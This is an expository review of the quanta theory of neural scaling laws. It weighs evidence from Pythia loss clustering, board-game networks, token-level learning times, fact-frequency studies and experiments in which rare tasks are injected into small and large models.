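Nobody has a list of the skills needed to predict text, so the test on language models had to be indirect. Michaud and colleagues measured the average loss of seven Pythia models, with 19 million to 6.4 billion parameters outside the embeddings. Across the six smallest, loss fell as a power law in parameter count with exponent 0.083. The largest did not fit, and they left it out. If the quanta model is right, the frequency with which each quantum is used should be proportional to its rank to the power −1.083.

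To estimate these frequencies, they first had to find quanta. For each of 10,000 tokens, they computed the gradient of the loss on that token with respect to the model's parameters. If the model predicts two tokens using the same internal mechanism, their gradients should point in similar directions. They then grouped the tokens by the angles between their gradients, using a standard clustering method. This method takes a lot of compute, so they used only the smallest Pythia model. They chose tokens that it predicted correctly with high confidence, and excluded those it could predict by copying a repeated phrase.

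Most clusters contained a single predicted token, usually predicted for a consistent reason. In a small model trained on children's stories, one cluster consisted of commas predicted after an opening time phrase such as "One day". When the researchers ranked the Pythia clusters by size, the sizes between ranks 100 and 1,000 fell with a slope of about −1.24, against the expected −1.08. They estimated the uncertainty at 0.2 or more and concluded that the two slopes agree.

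This is weak evidence. A slope between −1.04 and −1.44 means an α between 0.04 and 0.44. Halving the reducible loss takes about 33 million times as many quanta at the low end of that range and about five times as many at the high end, so the measurement hardly constrains the theory. The method also gave a slope of about −1.1 on multitask sparse parity, where the true slope is known to be −1.4. The sample is small too. If 10,000 tokens were spread over 1,000 skills according to the expected law, the skill at rank 100 would have about 12 tokens and the one at rank 1,000 only one.

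The expected slope is uncertain. Michaud and colleagues give 0.083 as the exponent of the mean loss, which would imply a slope of −1.083, but the derivation is about the reducible loss. If some of the loss is irreducible, fitting a power law to the total loss gives too small an exponent. Chinchilla's exponent of 0.46, fitted with a separate term for irreducible loss, would imply a slope of −1.46. The measured slope of −1.24 is between these two values.

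The other exponents are also inconclusive. From the Pythia models' exponent of 0.083, the theory predicts an exponent of about 0.077 for training steps, but the measured values were between 0.037 and 0.06. Michaud and colleagues also compared parameter and data exponents from earlier studies of many kinds of network, and found them too messy to support or contradict the model. In a December 2023 talk, Michaud said that whether the theory describes language modelling is "kind of complicated".

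### Objections to the premises

Michaud and colleagues think their riskiest assumption is probably that everything a network learns is discrete. On the parity tasks, a network has either solved a task or not, so the losses cluster around two values, but the losses of the Pythia models do not. The researchers tracked the loss on single tokens from the smallest model to the largest. For some tokens the loss dropped at one size, but for most it improved at several.

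They explain this with two terms from genetics. A token is monogenic if its prediction depends on one quantum, and polygenic if it depends on several. On a polygenic token, each new quantum lowers the loss a little, so the overall curve looks gradual. For the same reason, a task improves suddenly if it depends on a single quantum or on several close together in the Q Sequence, and gradually if its quanta are spread out. However, any smooth curve can be approximated by a sum of many small steps, so the loss curves alone cannot refute this explanation. The researchers acknowledge that a smooth process might be a simpler explanation. The sudden drops are also uncertain, because there was only one training run per model size and some drops may be noise. Averaging over several runs would show whether a drop always occurs at the same size.

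If most tokens are polygenic, the derivation's assumption of one quantum per example is wrong, but how much this matters depends on how the quanta combine. If their gains add up, the expected loss is still a sum over quanta of frequency times gain, and the scaling law still holds. It holds less well if a token needs all of its quanta at once. Suppose each token needs three quanta, drawn independently, and α = 0.083. A network with a thousand quanta has each of the three with probability 0.46, so it predicts about 10% of tokens. With a million quanta it predicts about 34%. The share of tokens it fails on falls from 90% to 66%, whereas with one quantum per token it would fall from 54% to 30%. The curve is flatter at first and approaches the predicted exponent only once the network has nearly all the quanta it needs.

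The model also treats the quanta as independent, although some skills depend on others. Its creators suggest that a hierarchy of dependencies might be more realistic. Liu and colleagues' simulation showed that such dependencies can reverse the order of learning. A prerequisite may not lower the loss until the network also has the skill that depends on it, and then the prerequisite's frequency is a poor predictor of when the network will learn it. A defender of the model could move prerequisites up in the order by counting them as used whenever a dependent skill is used, but that would not solve this problem.

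The easiest assumption to relax is that every quantum needs the same capacity. If the k-th quantum needs parameters in proportion to k^β, then n quanta need about n^(β+1). The loss still follows a power law in network size, but the exponent becomes α/(β+1). The measured exponent then depends on both how often the quanta are used and how many parameters they need, so it no longer gives α. Networks that store features in overlapping directions, which a later section covers, may not need a fixed number of parameters per feature.

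### Frequent board positions that matter little

Board games provide another test, because the frequency of a position is easy to count. Neumann and Gros (2024), in *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law*, studied networks trained with AlphaZero, which learns games by playing against itself. Position frequencies in Connect Four and Pentago followed Zipf's law, with exponents between about 0.8 and 1.0. The law comes largely from the rules of the games, because each move opens several continuations, so later positions are more numerous and individually rarer. Even random play produces a similar distribution.

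The networks had the lowest loss on the most frequent positions, as the quanta model predicts. These positions are also the hardest for a conventional search program, because they occur early and have the most possible continuations, so frequency mattered more here than difficulty as a search program would measure it. But the loss rose smoothly with frequency rank, without the sudden step from learned to unlearned positions that the model implies. Neumann and Gros attribute this to positions not being independent quanta. The exponents also imply that the positions cannot themselves be the quanta, since the quanta model requires an exponent above 1.

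In Oware and Checkers, larger networks played better up to a certain size and then worse. Players in both games remove pieces until few are left, so the same late positions recur across many games and are among the most frequent. In Oware, they make up more than 80% of positions beyond a frequency rank of about 100. They matter little for playing strength, because so few moves are left that even an unguided search can find the best one. The largest Oware networks had lower loss than smaller networks on these late positions, but higher loss on the openings, which matter most.

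This contradicts the quanta model in one respect, because a larger network should keep everything a smaller one has learned and add to it. The largest Oware network first improved on the openings and then got worse at them during training. Neumann and Gros suggest that self-play is responsible, since the estimated value of an opening changes as the network improves, while the value of a nearly finished game stays the same. The network would then lose what it learned about openings but keep what it learned about endings. They have not tested this explanation directly, and removing all late moves from the training data did not solve the problem. The effect of late positions was also harder to see in Checkers.

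In the training loss, an error on a trivial ending counted as much as an equal error on an opening that decides games.

### Where the power law could come from

QH3 assumes a power law. Brill (2024), in *Neural Scaling Laws Rooted in the Data Distribution*, tries to derive one from percolation theory, the mathematics of how randomly linked points form clusters. The possible inputs are points on a high-dimensional grid, and two neighbouring points are linked if the same function gives the right answer at both. Brill assumes that the way inputs are encoded is unrelated to the structure of the task, so the links can be treated as random. Each cluster is a set of inputs that a network can handle with one function.

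The result depends on the share of neighbouring points that are linked. Below a critical share, there are many separate clusters, which Brill identifies with quanta. At the critical share, the number of clusters of size s is proportional to s^(−5/2) if the grid has at least six dimensions, and Brill finds that the k-th largest cluster has a size proportional to k^(−2). The loss from ignoring a cluster is about proportional to its size, so α + 1 = 2 and α = 1. Above the critical share, one giant cluster dominates, and the network learns by approximating a single smooth function ever more closely, which is how earlier theories explain scaling laws without quanta.

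The value α = 1 is doubtful. The derivation ranks each cluster by the share of points that lie in clusters of at least its size, but the rank should be the number of such clusters. With that correction, the size of the cluster of rank k is proportional to k^(−2/3), which falls too slowly for the quanta model's sum to converge. Even if the derivation were correct, α = 1 is far above the exponents of about 0.1 that Brill cites as common in practice. This comparison is loose, because Brill measures network size in effective degrees of freedom and leaves open how to convert these into parameters.

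In the theory, a network does best by giving more degrees of freedom to large clusters than to small ones, and none to clusters beyond a certain rank. For a standard ReLU network with α = 1, the k-th largest cluster gets about 1/k as many as the largest. The loss on each cluster falls gradually as its share grows, so common skills keep improving while the network starts on rarer ones. A network can therefore learn skills in order of frequency even if the skills are not discrete.

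*Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language* (2026) gives a formula that predicts the data-scaling exponent from measured statistics of the text, with no fitted parameters and no artificial model of the data. The predictions closely matched the exponents of GPT-2-style and LLaMA-style models trained from scratch on TinyStories and WikiText. If an exponent can be predicted this way, a power law is poor evidence for quanta in particular.

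### When parameters and data both run short

In the original model, parameters and data each limit the number of quanta learned, and the tighter limit applies. Its creators acknowledge that in practice a larger network can partly make up for a shortage of data, and more data can partly make up for a smaller network. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, tested a version that combines the two limits. They trained models of five sizes, from 72 million to 1.4 billion parameters, on 100, 200, 300 or 400 million unique tokens. For each of the 20 combinations, they repeated the data as often as was useful and tuned the settings separately.

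The Chinchilla formula has separate terms for parameters and data, so it predicts that reducing the data raises the loss by the same amount for every model. In the experiments, the loss rose more for larger models. A limit on the number of quanta explains this, because a small model reaches its capacity before it has learned all it could from even the smaller dataset, while a large model is limited by the data.

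Xu and colleagues proposed a law called SoftQ. For N parameters and U different tokens, it is

L = E + (A/N^ρ + B/U^(ρ/(1+α)))^(α/ρ),

where E is the irreducible loss, A and B are constants, and ρ sets how sharply the limit switches from one resource to the other. With unlimited data, the exponent for parameters is α, and with unlimited parameters the exponent for data is α/(1+α), as in the original model. Suppose the parameters alone would allow 1,000 quanta, and the data alone would allow 1,000 too. With ρ = 1, the model learns 500, and with very large ρ it learns nearly 1,000, which is the original rule. The researchers call the version with ρ = 1 the Quanta law.

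They compared these laws with the Chinchilla formula and with a 2023 law by Muennighoff and colleagues for repeated data. The table gives the typical error in each law's predicted loss, first on all 20 models, then on the five models with 400 million tokens when fitted only to the other 15, and finally when fitted to separate experiments by Kim and colleagues (2026).

| Law | Fitted constants | All 20 models | Held-out 400M models | Kim and colleagues' data |
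|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla | 5 | 0.027 | 0.031 | 0.040 |
| Muennighoff and colleagues | 7 | 0.023 | 0.033 | 0.033 |
| Quanta | 4 | 0.013 | 0.015 | 0.024 |
| SoftQ | 5 | 0.008 | 0.006 | 0.008 |

The Quanta law has fewer constants than the Chinchilla formula and about half its error, and SoftQ does better still. These results support the idea that parameters and data jointly limit some quantity that grows with scale, but they do not show that this quantity is a number of discrete skills, since the laws describe only the total loss. The held-out test extends the data by only a third, and all the models are small by current standards.

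For a model of unlimited size, SoftQ's fitted loss falls as the amount of data to the power −0.125, which gives another estimate of α, 1/7 or about 0.14. Halving the reducible loss would then take 128 times as many quanta, compared with 4,200 times for the Pythia exponent. But the same fit puts the irreducible loss at 0.306, while the largest model trained on 100 million tokens had a loss of about 3.35. The estimate of α therefore depends on extrapolating the curve far below any measured loss.

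## Learning order measured in language models

To test claims A and B on real text, researchers track single tokens or facts and compare when a model learns them with how often they occur. Use frequency is harder to measure than learning time because, without a list of skills, researchers can only count a proxy for it.

### What researchers can count

A count of the token "Florence" includes every sentence that mentions the city, whatever skill the sentence requires. In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2023) estimated how often a particular fact appeared in a model's training data by counting the documents that mention a pair of names. For the question of which city the poet Dante was born in, they counted documents that mention both Dante and Florence.

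To check this method, the researchers took 300 quiz questions and, for each, read one document that contained both the name in the question and the name in the answer. A third of the documents contained enough to answer the question, another 27% contained something relevant, and 40% did not help. Counting documents for each name separately worked less well. When fewer than five documents contained both names, neither count was related to the models' accuracy.

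Some studies can't search the training text because the developer hasn't released it. They use a stand-in, such as the number of publications on a topic, which reflects the frequency of any one fact even less closely than a search would.

### A learning time for every token

Wang and colleagues followed single tokens through training. Their longest run trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters on 300 billion tokens of Chinese and English text, mathematics and code. At a series of checkpoints (saved copies of the model), they recorded the loss on every token of a fixed validation set, which is text kept out of training. Two occurrences of "Florence" count as two tokens here, because each has its own context. They then fitted the loss on each token with a sigmoid, a curve that stays level, drops, and levels off again:

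ℓ(a) = ℓ_end + Δ·[1 − σ(λ(a − τ))], where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

In this run, a is the number of training steps. The loss falls by Δ in total and ends at ℓ_end. The learning time τ is the step at which half of the drop has happened. A larger λ makes the drop more abrupt, and the middle 80% of it takes about 4.4/λ steps.

The downward slope of such a curve is a bell-shaped pulse centred on τ, with area Δ. The slope of the total loss is the average of all the tokens' pulses. If every pulse had the same shape g, only the timing would differ between tokens, and

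−dL/da ≈ ∫ p(τ) g(a − τ) dτ.

The learning-time spectrum p(τ) gives the share of tokens with learning time τ. If each token's loss drops by 0.8 when it is learned, and 5,000 tokens out of a million have learning times in some long stretch of training, the average loss falls by about 0.004 over that stretch. For the reducible loss to fall as a^(−α), the spectrum must fall as τ^(−(α+1)).

The measured spectrum had a long tail and roughly followed a power law. Wang and colleagues replaced each token's pulse with the average pulse and combined that average with the spectrum. The resulting slope closely matched the measured slope of the validation loss.

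They repeated the analysis for the other two kinds of scale, data and network size. They trained a 290-million-parameter model 50 times on between 1 and 35 billion tokens, and 60 models of about 400 million to 6 billion parameters on 10 billion tokens each. Here τ is the amount of data or the model size at which the loss on a token drops. The spectrum was again long-tailed, and the reconstruction worked again. In further checks on 19-million-parameter models with different data mixtures and tokenizers, the reconstruction accounted for 96% to 99% of the variation in the slope.

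### Whether the steps are in the data or in the fit

These results on real text are consistent with the quanta model, but the fits can't show that learning is discrete. A sigmoid fitted to a gradually declining loss still returns a τ. The formula also makes every fitted pulse the same bell shape, apart from height and width, so some similarity between pulses is guaranteed. Wang and colleagues compared the average pulse for each of seven kinds of text with the overall average and found cosine similarities of at least 0.999. But cosine similarity ignores height, and averaging over many tokens hides differences between them.

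The match between the rebuilt slope and the measured one has a weakness similar to that of the Pythia curves, because a sum of enough small steps can reproduce any smooth decline. The match shows that the fits follow the losses well on average and that, in the fits, the time of the main drop varies between tokens much more than its shape does. A single sigmoid can represent only one drop, but Michaud and colleagues found that the loss on most Pythia tokens improved at several model sizes. Wang and colleagues say they use the sigmoid to extract the main learning event from noisy curves, and don't claim that the loss follows it exactly.

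*Understanding Scaling Laws With Token-Level Analysis* found, by contrast, that the loss curves of single tokens in the OLMo-2 language model were varied and often noisy, with no obvious shared form. Power laws fitted a substantial fraction of them well. The smooth scaling law appeared only after averaging over many tokens. If a power law describes a token's loss, its learning is spread over all of training, so τ means little.

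Repeated runs give better evidence that the steps are real. Wang and colleagues trained three models from different random starts and found that the loss on the same tokens dropped at similar times, although they show only selected examples. Chang, Tu and Bergen (2024), in *Characterizing Learning Curves During Language Model Pre-Training*, also found sudden rises and falls in the loss on single tokens that were surprisingly consistent across runs. Noise alone wouldn't produce that agreement. Fitting sigmoids and power laws to the loss on the same tokens, then scoring both on checkpoints left out of the fit, would still be useful.

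### Frequent tokens come earlier

The order of learning doesn't depend on whether the steps are sharp. Wang and colleagues sorted tokens by their frequency in the corpus and found that models learned more frequent tokens sooner on average, with only small fluctuations across the whole range. This supports claim A for real text. Chang and colleagues had already found the same order. They also found that models reached a lower final loss on frequent tokens and were less likely to forget them later in training.

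Other properties of a token also predict when a model learns it. Chang and colleagues describe training as the early learning of n-grams (short sequences of consecutive tokens), followed by gradual improvement on the rarer ones. Wang and colleagues measured how much preceding text a model needs to reach 90% of its full predictive performance on a token. The more preceding text a token needed, the later models learned it, and the last group they learned needed more than 256 tokens of context. Models learned books, papers and general web text first, then mathematics and factual text, and then reasoning and code. This order may partly reflect how much of each kind of text the training data contains.

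Some tokens had no learning time because their loss never dropped during the run. These tokens may depend on rare skills, but they may also be impossible to predict, like the result of a coin toss, and the loss curve would look the same. The loss on other tokens rose during training, and Wang and colleagues allowed the sigmoid to slope upwards to describe this forgetting.

The researchers could examine unlearned examples more closely in an artificial task where every answer is predictable, evaluating arithmetic expressions modulo 23 with up to ten operations. Some examples remained unlearned after 400,000 steps. The researchers went back to earlier checkpoints and resumed training with wrong answers in 5% of the data. When the wrong answers were in examples the model had not been able to learn, the validation loss hardly changed, so at that stage those examples were about as useful to the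 network as noise. When the wrong answers were in examples it had learned early, the model forgot some of what it had learned.

### Speeding up learning by changing frequencies

Learning times can also guide the choice of training data. Wang and colleagues trained a 290-million-parameter model and estimated the learning times of a billion random tokens. They scored each text sample by the share of its tokens with learning times between steps 2,000 and 3,800, and divided the samples into ten groups by score. They then resumed training at step 2,000, drawing more often from the top groups and less often from the bottom ones. They reweighted whole samples because a model has to process all the preceding text to predict a single token. The validation loss fell 11% faster than with the original mixture.

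In a second test, they predicted each sample's future loss by extending a power law, and kept shifting weight towards the samples with the largest predicted improvement. A model trained this way on 5 billion tokens reached the same loss about 1.12 times as fast. Both gains are modest and come from models with only 290 million parameters.

The arithmetic task gave larger effects and shows why the method works. The researchers sorted the examples by when a reference run learned them, and moved 10 percentage points of sampling probability from examples the model already knew to examples it was about to learn. The model reached a target loss 2.3 times as fast when they did this a quarter of the way through training, and 5.6 times as fast when they did it three quarters of the way through. The model learned the examples earlier, but the drops in loss were no sharper.

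Adding extra samples of examples that the network would normally learn much later gave little benefit over 10,000 steps. Raising a skill's frequency therefore speeds up learning mainly when the network is ready to learn that skill. This is consistent with the dependencies between skills in Liu and colleagues' simulations.

### How often a model must meet a fact

Researchers can test a model's knowledge of facts directly by asking it questions. Kandpal and colleagues did this in a study first released in 2022, using two sets of quiz questions and several families of models. The largest BLOOM model, with 176 billion parameters, answered about 25% of questions correctly when 10 training documents were relevant to the question, and more than 55% when 10,000 were. On questions with more than 100,000 relevant documents, it was over four times as accurate as the smallest BLOOM model, which has 560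 million parameters.

"Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge" tests for a causal link between relevant documents and accuracy by training a 4.8-billion-parameter model twice. The first run used a full web corpus, and the second left out the documents relevant to a sample of the questions, about 30% of the corpus. Accuracy fell sharply on questions that originally had many relevant documents, and little on those that had few, which the first model already answered poorly. The test confirms that the model learns the facts from these documents. But because it removed all the relevant documents for a question, it doesn't show how accuracy changes between, say, 10 documents and 1,000.

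Putting a paragraph containing the answer in front of each question raised accuracy most on questions with few relevant documents in the training data. The models could therefore understand these questions but had not stored the answers. A simple search engine that fetched paragraphs from Wikipedia also helped most on rare facts.

Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, asked how often facts must occur before a model represents them linearly. They studied 24 relations, such as a country and its largest city, or a musician and their instrument. A relation has a linear representation if a single matrix and offset can turn the model's internal vector for any subject ("Miles Davis") into the vector for the right object ("trumpet"). The researchers estimated the matrix from eight examples, then used it to edit the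 vector for one subject and measured how often the model named another subject's object, such as "guitar" for Davis. They counted a relation as nearly perfectly linear when this succeeded more than 90% of the time.

The models were OLMo, with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters, and GPT-J, with 6 billion. OLMo's developers have released its exact training batches, so the researchers could search all 2 trillion training tokens and count each time a subject and its object appeared in the same training sequence. For GPT-J, they had to count by document, which gave nearly the same numbers when they tried it on OLMo. The success of the edits had a correlation of 0.82 with these joint counts, compared with 0.66 for counts of the subject and 0.59 for counts of the object.

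Relations were almost always linear when their pairs occurred together, on average, more than about 1,000 times for the 7-billion-parameter OLMo model, 2,000 for GPT-J and 4,000 for the smaller OLMo. The threshold may be lower in larger models, but three models, one of them trained on different data, are too few to show this.

The researchers checked OLMo at eight points in training, after between 41 billion and 2 trillion tokens, and the threshold number of occurrences did not depend on the stage. A pair that occurs 1,000 times in the first 41 billion tokens has a frequency of one in 41 million. By the end of training, a frequency of one in 2 billion is enough to reach the same count. If learning a pair takes a fixed number of occurrences, the learning time is proportional to 1/p, as the quanta model assumes and the Domino model does not. But the threshold is an average over all the pairs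 in a relation, so it is a poor guide to any single fact.

A model can also know facts without representing them this way. A star and its constellation occurred together only about 21 times on average, and the edits worked 44% of the time in the 7-billion-parameter model. Given five examples in the prompt, the model still named the right constellation for 84% of the stars. A model can therefore learn a fact that occurs less often than the threshold. Merullo and colleagues make no causal claim, because testing one would require retraining the models on altered data.

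### Fact frequency and model size in newer models

More recent studies cover more models, but researchers often can't count how frequently something appears in the training text. For *Predictable Confabulations*, Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026) asked 38 models for ten academic references on each of 24 topics. An automated service, which Smith co-founded, checked the references against publication databases. When compared with 301 human ratings, the service had never accepted an invented reference, though it had rejected some real ones. The quality score runs from 0 to 1 and combines whether a reference is correct with whether it is relevant.

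As a stand-in for frequency, they used S, the number of scholarly works on the topic. For 16 models of between 1 billion and 405 billion parameters, they fitted

quality = σ(1.48·log₁₀P + 0.46·log₁₀S − 5.19),

where the constants imply that P is in billions of parameters. The formula gives these values:

| Parameters | 32 works on the topic | 10,000 works | 1.2 million works |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 0.04 | 0.12 | 0.26 |
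| 70 billion | 0.15 | 0.35 | 0.58 |
| 405 billion | 0.35 | 0.62 | 0.81 |

In this fit, a model ten times larger does as well on a topic about 1,600 times rarer. Size alone explains 42% of the variance in quality and the topic another 18%. Models of equal size can still differ by as much as 0.23.

Larger models also correctly recalled less-cited works within topics, as claim B predicts. The correct references from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model had a median of 2,419 citations, compared with 806 for the 405-billion version. A 1-billion Llama model gave nine references for political science, and eight were the same famous book, Robert Dahl's *Polyarchy*, with different years.

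The topic count measures more than frequency, because each model chose its own ten references and a topic with 32 works has hardly any famous ones to choose from, compared with many for a topic with a million. DeepSeek V4 Pro, the largest model at 1.6 trillion parameters, scored 0.90 on climate change and 0.43 on preventing school dropout in rural areas, which has 32 works. Some of that gap could come from the shortage of famous works on the smaller topic.

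Smith and colleagues estimate that reaching 0.90 on the rural topic would take about 50 trillion parameters, although the rounded constants above give about 33 trillion. Kandpal and colleagues earlier extended a straight line through the BLOOM results and concluded that matching people on rare facts would take more than 10^18 parameters. The two studies measure different things, but both extrapolate so far beyond any tested model that their estimates depend mostly on the shape of the curve.

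In very small models, the effect of frequency can disappear. *Anchored Decoding* (2026) measured the share of correct claims in model-written biographies of people who are mentioned anywhere from very rarely to very frequently. Llama 3.1 70B got a much smaller share right for rarely mentioned people, while a 1.8-billion-parameter model did poorly on everyone. The smaller model was also less well trained, so its size may not be the only reason.

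### Separating frequency from difficulty

Rare items in text are often harder too, so all these correlations mix the effects of frequency and difficulty. A rare token tends to need more context. A rare fact may appear in only one wording, while a common one appears in hundreds, and a joint count does not measure this variety. Merullo and colleagues did not study how the texts presented each fact, though they suspect that it matters little.

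Kandpal and colleagues tested whether questions with fewer relevant documents are harder to answer from a text, by measuring how well people answered the same questions when given the relevant text. People did best on the questions with the fewest relevant documents, so those questions were not harder in this sense. But a fact can be easy to read and still hard to store, such as an arbitrary date.

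Comparisons between models have a similar problem. Newer models are often larger and trained on better data, so a gain on rare facts may come from either. Even when the data are the same, we can't determine from such a comparison whether a model misses a fact because it lacks capacity or because it needs more training. The next section covers experiments that avoid some of these problems by injecting tasks into OLMo's training data at chosen frequencies.

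The arithmetic task shows that difficulty alone can set the order. Wang and colleagues trained one model on expressions of ten lengths, all equally common, and it learned the short ones first and the long ones last. They trained another on a mixture in which the shortest expressions made up about 65% of the data and the longest about 0.6%. Among the examples that both models learned, the two learning orders had a correlation of 0.87, so a large change in frequencies had only a limited effect. However, the short expressions in the second mixture were both the easiest and the most common. A mixture in which long expressions are common and short ones rare would show whether frequency can reverse the order.

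## Why small networks lose rare tasks

To separate frequency from difficulty, Huang and colleagues invented tasks and chose how often each appeared. They started with a linear model simple enough to solve exactly, and proved that in this model the best network of a given size has the common skills and lacks the rare ones. Then they trained language models of five sizes on ordinary text with an invented task mixed in.

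### Ranking features by utility

The linear model has to solve K tasks, and task k makes up a share pₖ of the examples. Each input is a list of 1,024 random numbers. The right answer to a task depends on certain weighted sums of these numbers, called the task's features, and no two tasks share a feature. The strength sₖⱼ of feature j of task k is the amount that lacking the feature adds to the loss on that task. In this model, a task is complex if its strengths fall off slowly, because a network then needs many features to do it well.

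The network first compresses the input into N numbers, using an encoder that all tasks share. Each task then has its own decoder, which computes the answer from those N numbers, so the tasks compete only for room in the encoder. Let cₖⱼ be the share of a feature that the encoder preserves, from 0 to 1. With the best possible decoders, the expected loss is

L = Σₖ Σⱼ pₖsₖⱼ(1 − cₖⱼ).

The shares cₖⱼ add up to at most N, because the encoder outputs only N numbers. The loss is therefore lowest when the encoder fully preserves the N features with the largest values of

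uₖⱼ = pₖsₖⱼ

and none of the others. This product is the feature's utility. The result resembles that of Saxe and colleagues, whose linear networks with N hidden units end up with the N strongest modes, but here the ranking includes the frequency of each task explicitly.

Suppose a common task makes up 99% of the examples and its j-th feature has strength 1/j². A rare task makes up the other 1% and has a single feature, with strength 1 and utility 0.01. The common task's ninth feature has utility 0.0122 and its tenth has 0.0099, so the rare feature ranks tenth.

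| Width | Features in the best encoder | Loss on common task | Loss on rare task | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 common | 0.645 | 1 | 0.648 |
| 3 | 3 common | 0.284 | 1 | 0.291 |
| 9 | 9 common | 0.105 | 1 | 0.114 |
| 10 | 9 common, 1 rare | 0.105 | 0 | 0.104 |
| 11 | 10 common, 1 rare | 0.095 | 0 | 0.094 |

At width 9, the network has removed 93% of the expected loss but still fails the rare task completely. If the rare task made up 0.1% of the examples, the network would need width 32 to start learning it, and at 0.01% it would need width 100. With these strengths, a task that is ten times rarer needs an encoder about three times as wide.

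The order in which a network learns features depends on the complexity of the tasks as well as their frequency. Suppose task A makes up 10% of the examples and its jth feature has strength 1/j³, while task B makes up 5% and its jth feature has strength 1/j. A's first feature has the highest utility, but B's second and third features (0.025 and 0.017) both rank above A's second (0.0125). Huang and colleagues trained networks on 32 tasks, with the most common the simplest and the rarest the most complex. Some networks learned the third feature of a rare, complex task before the third feature of a more common one. The utilities still predicted the loss on each task well.

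In that experiment, the first feature of every task had strength 1, so the complex tasks had more total loss to remove. This is probably why the result seems to contradict the paper's main claim, that small networks lose tasks that are rare and complex. If every task had the same total loss, a complex task would split it among many weak features, and most of these would come late in the ranking.

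Training found the encoders that the theorem describes. In the simplest test, each of 32 tasks had one feature, and the kth most common task had a frequency proportional to k^(−2), so a network of width N should learn exactly the N most common tasks. Networks of 17 widths matched this prediction almost perfectly. In a separate setting with many features per task, the researchers extended training from 100,000 steps to a million. The loss on tasks that did not fit stayed near that of a network that always predicts the average answer, so in this model the small networks were not just slow to learn the rare tasks.

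### How common tasks erase a rare one

The ranking compares networks after training. During training, examples of a rare task appear only occasionally, and in between, the parameters it shares with common tasks are updated many times for those tasks.

Suppose the encoder has a single unit, which can point towards a common task's feature or a rare task's feature at right angles to it. Let θ be the angle between the unit and the common feature, and η the learning rate. Each update on the common task reduces θ by about η sin 2θ, and each update on the rare task increases it by the same amount. If a rare example turns the unit slightly away from the common feature, the next G common updates multiply θ by about e^(−2ηG). With η = 0.01, 20 common updates leave 67% of the angle and 200 leave 2%. When rare examples are far enough apart, the unit loses almost all its progress on the rare task before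 the next rare example arrives, which Huang and colleagues call an update-and-forget loop.

They argue that wide networks escape this loop because they can learn the common tasks so well that updates for those tasks become weak. Let G_F be the gradient from all the common tasks together, μ₁ the largest utility among their features, and δ the total utility of the common features that the encoder does not preserve. Then

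‖G_F‖ ≤ 2√(μ₁δ).

In the two-task example, μ₁ is 0.99. An encoder with the nine strongest common features leaves δ = 0.104, so the gradient can be at most 0.64. With the hundred strongest, the limit falls to 0.20.

This bound does not fully explain the difference between narrow and wide networks, because the actual gradient can be far below it. If an encoder holds exactly the nine strongest common features, the common-task gradient is zero. What matters is whether the common tasks pull the encoder back after a rare example has moved it. To work this out, Huang and colleagues rotate the weakest common feature in the encoder by an angle θ towards the rare feature. If μ_N is the utility of that common feature and u_r the utility of the rare one, the expected loss changes by

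ΔL = (μ_N − u_r) sin²θ.

If μ_N is larger than u_r, the loss rises and training undoes the rotation. If u_r is larger, the loss falls and the rare feature replaces the common one. The critical width is the smallest N for which μ_N ≤ u_r, which in the example is 10, as the ranking gave.

The formula also implies that the network learns slowly near the critical width, because the pull towards the rare feature is proportional to u_r − μ_N. This difference is 0.0001 at width 10 and 0.0031 at width 12, so the wider encoder initially learns the rare feature about 30 times faster. A network just wide enough for a rare task may therefore take a very long time to learn it and look too narrow until then.

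To test whether forgetting matters separately from capacity, the researchers varied the spacing of the rare examples but kept their total number the same. They withheld the rare task for between 64 and 1,280 steps, then put all the missed examples into one batch. The utilities depend only on long-run frequency, which was the same in every run, so the ranking predicts that spacing makes no difference.

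At every width, the encoder preserved less of the rare task when the gaps between its injections were longer, and the effect was much stronger in narrow networks. With the longest gap, narrow networks learned some of the rare task at each injection and lost nearly all of it before the next, while wide networks learned it gradually over training. Some networks of intermediate width learned the task only if the gaps were short. Gap length had little effect on the common tasks.

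The optimizer, as well as forgetting, may account for part of the effect. The rare task made up about 0.06% of the examples, so with the longest gap between injections, it supplied roughly 400 of the 512 examples in a single batch. Adam and gradient clipping, both used in these runs, limit how far one step can move the network, so the network probably learns less from 400 rare examples in one batch than from 400 spread over many. Under plain gradient descent, spacing has no effect in the one-unit model, to a first approximation, because only the total number of updates in each direction matters. But it is less clear how the optimizer would make the effect stronger in narrow networks, and the losses measured between injections are direct evidence of forgetting.

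### Rare tasks injected into language models

For the language-model experiments, Huang and colleagues trained OLMo models with nominal sizes of 4 million, 20 million, 300 million, 1 billion and 4 billion parameters, though the actual counts run from 7 million to 4.7 billion. They trained the models on up to 210 billion tokens of a public text corpus, in about 50,000 batches.

The researchers picked 100 tokens at random from the vocabulary and gave each a hidden value from 0 to 99. Each example in the comparison task has two of these tokens and a third that indicates whether the first has the smaller value. In the modular addition task, the third token is the one whose value is the sum of the other two values, modulo 100. Since the values are arbitrary, a model can't have learned them from ordinary text. Each task has 10,000 examples, and the researchers kept half for testing, so a model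 that only memorised its training examples would do badly.

Injection frequencies ranged from 7.8 × 10⁻³ to 2.4 × 10⁻⁸ per token. In the comparison runs, a batch has about 4.2 million tokens, so at the lowest frequency one example appears every ten batches. The whole run would include about 5,000 examples, roughly one for each pair in the training half.

Larger models learned the tasks at much lower frequencies than smaller ones, and did better on both training and test examples. On modular addition, only larger models showed grokking (a late jump from memorising examples to applying the rule), and only at higher frequencies. Within a single run, the model learned three tasks in order of frequency, which supports claim A. These were the injected comparison task and two similar tasks already in the text, such as adding two numbers below 100.

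When the comparison task had a frequency between 2.4 × 10⁻⁶ and 2.4 × 10⁻⁵, models of all sizes with the same loss on ordinary text had about the same loss on the task, so size only sped up learning. At 2.4 × 10⁻⁷, or one example per batch, the smaller models departed from this pattern one after another, and their task loss levelled off at different values. At this frequency, larger models also reached a lower task loss for the same amount of computation.

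The researchers repeated the spacing test by injecting n examples every n batches, with n from 1 to 100. The task loss was almost the same for short gaps and clearly higher for long ones.

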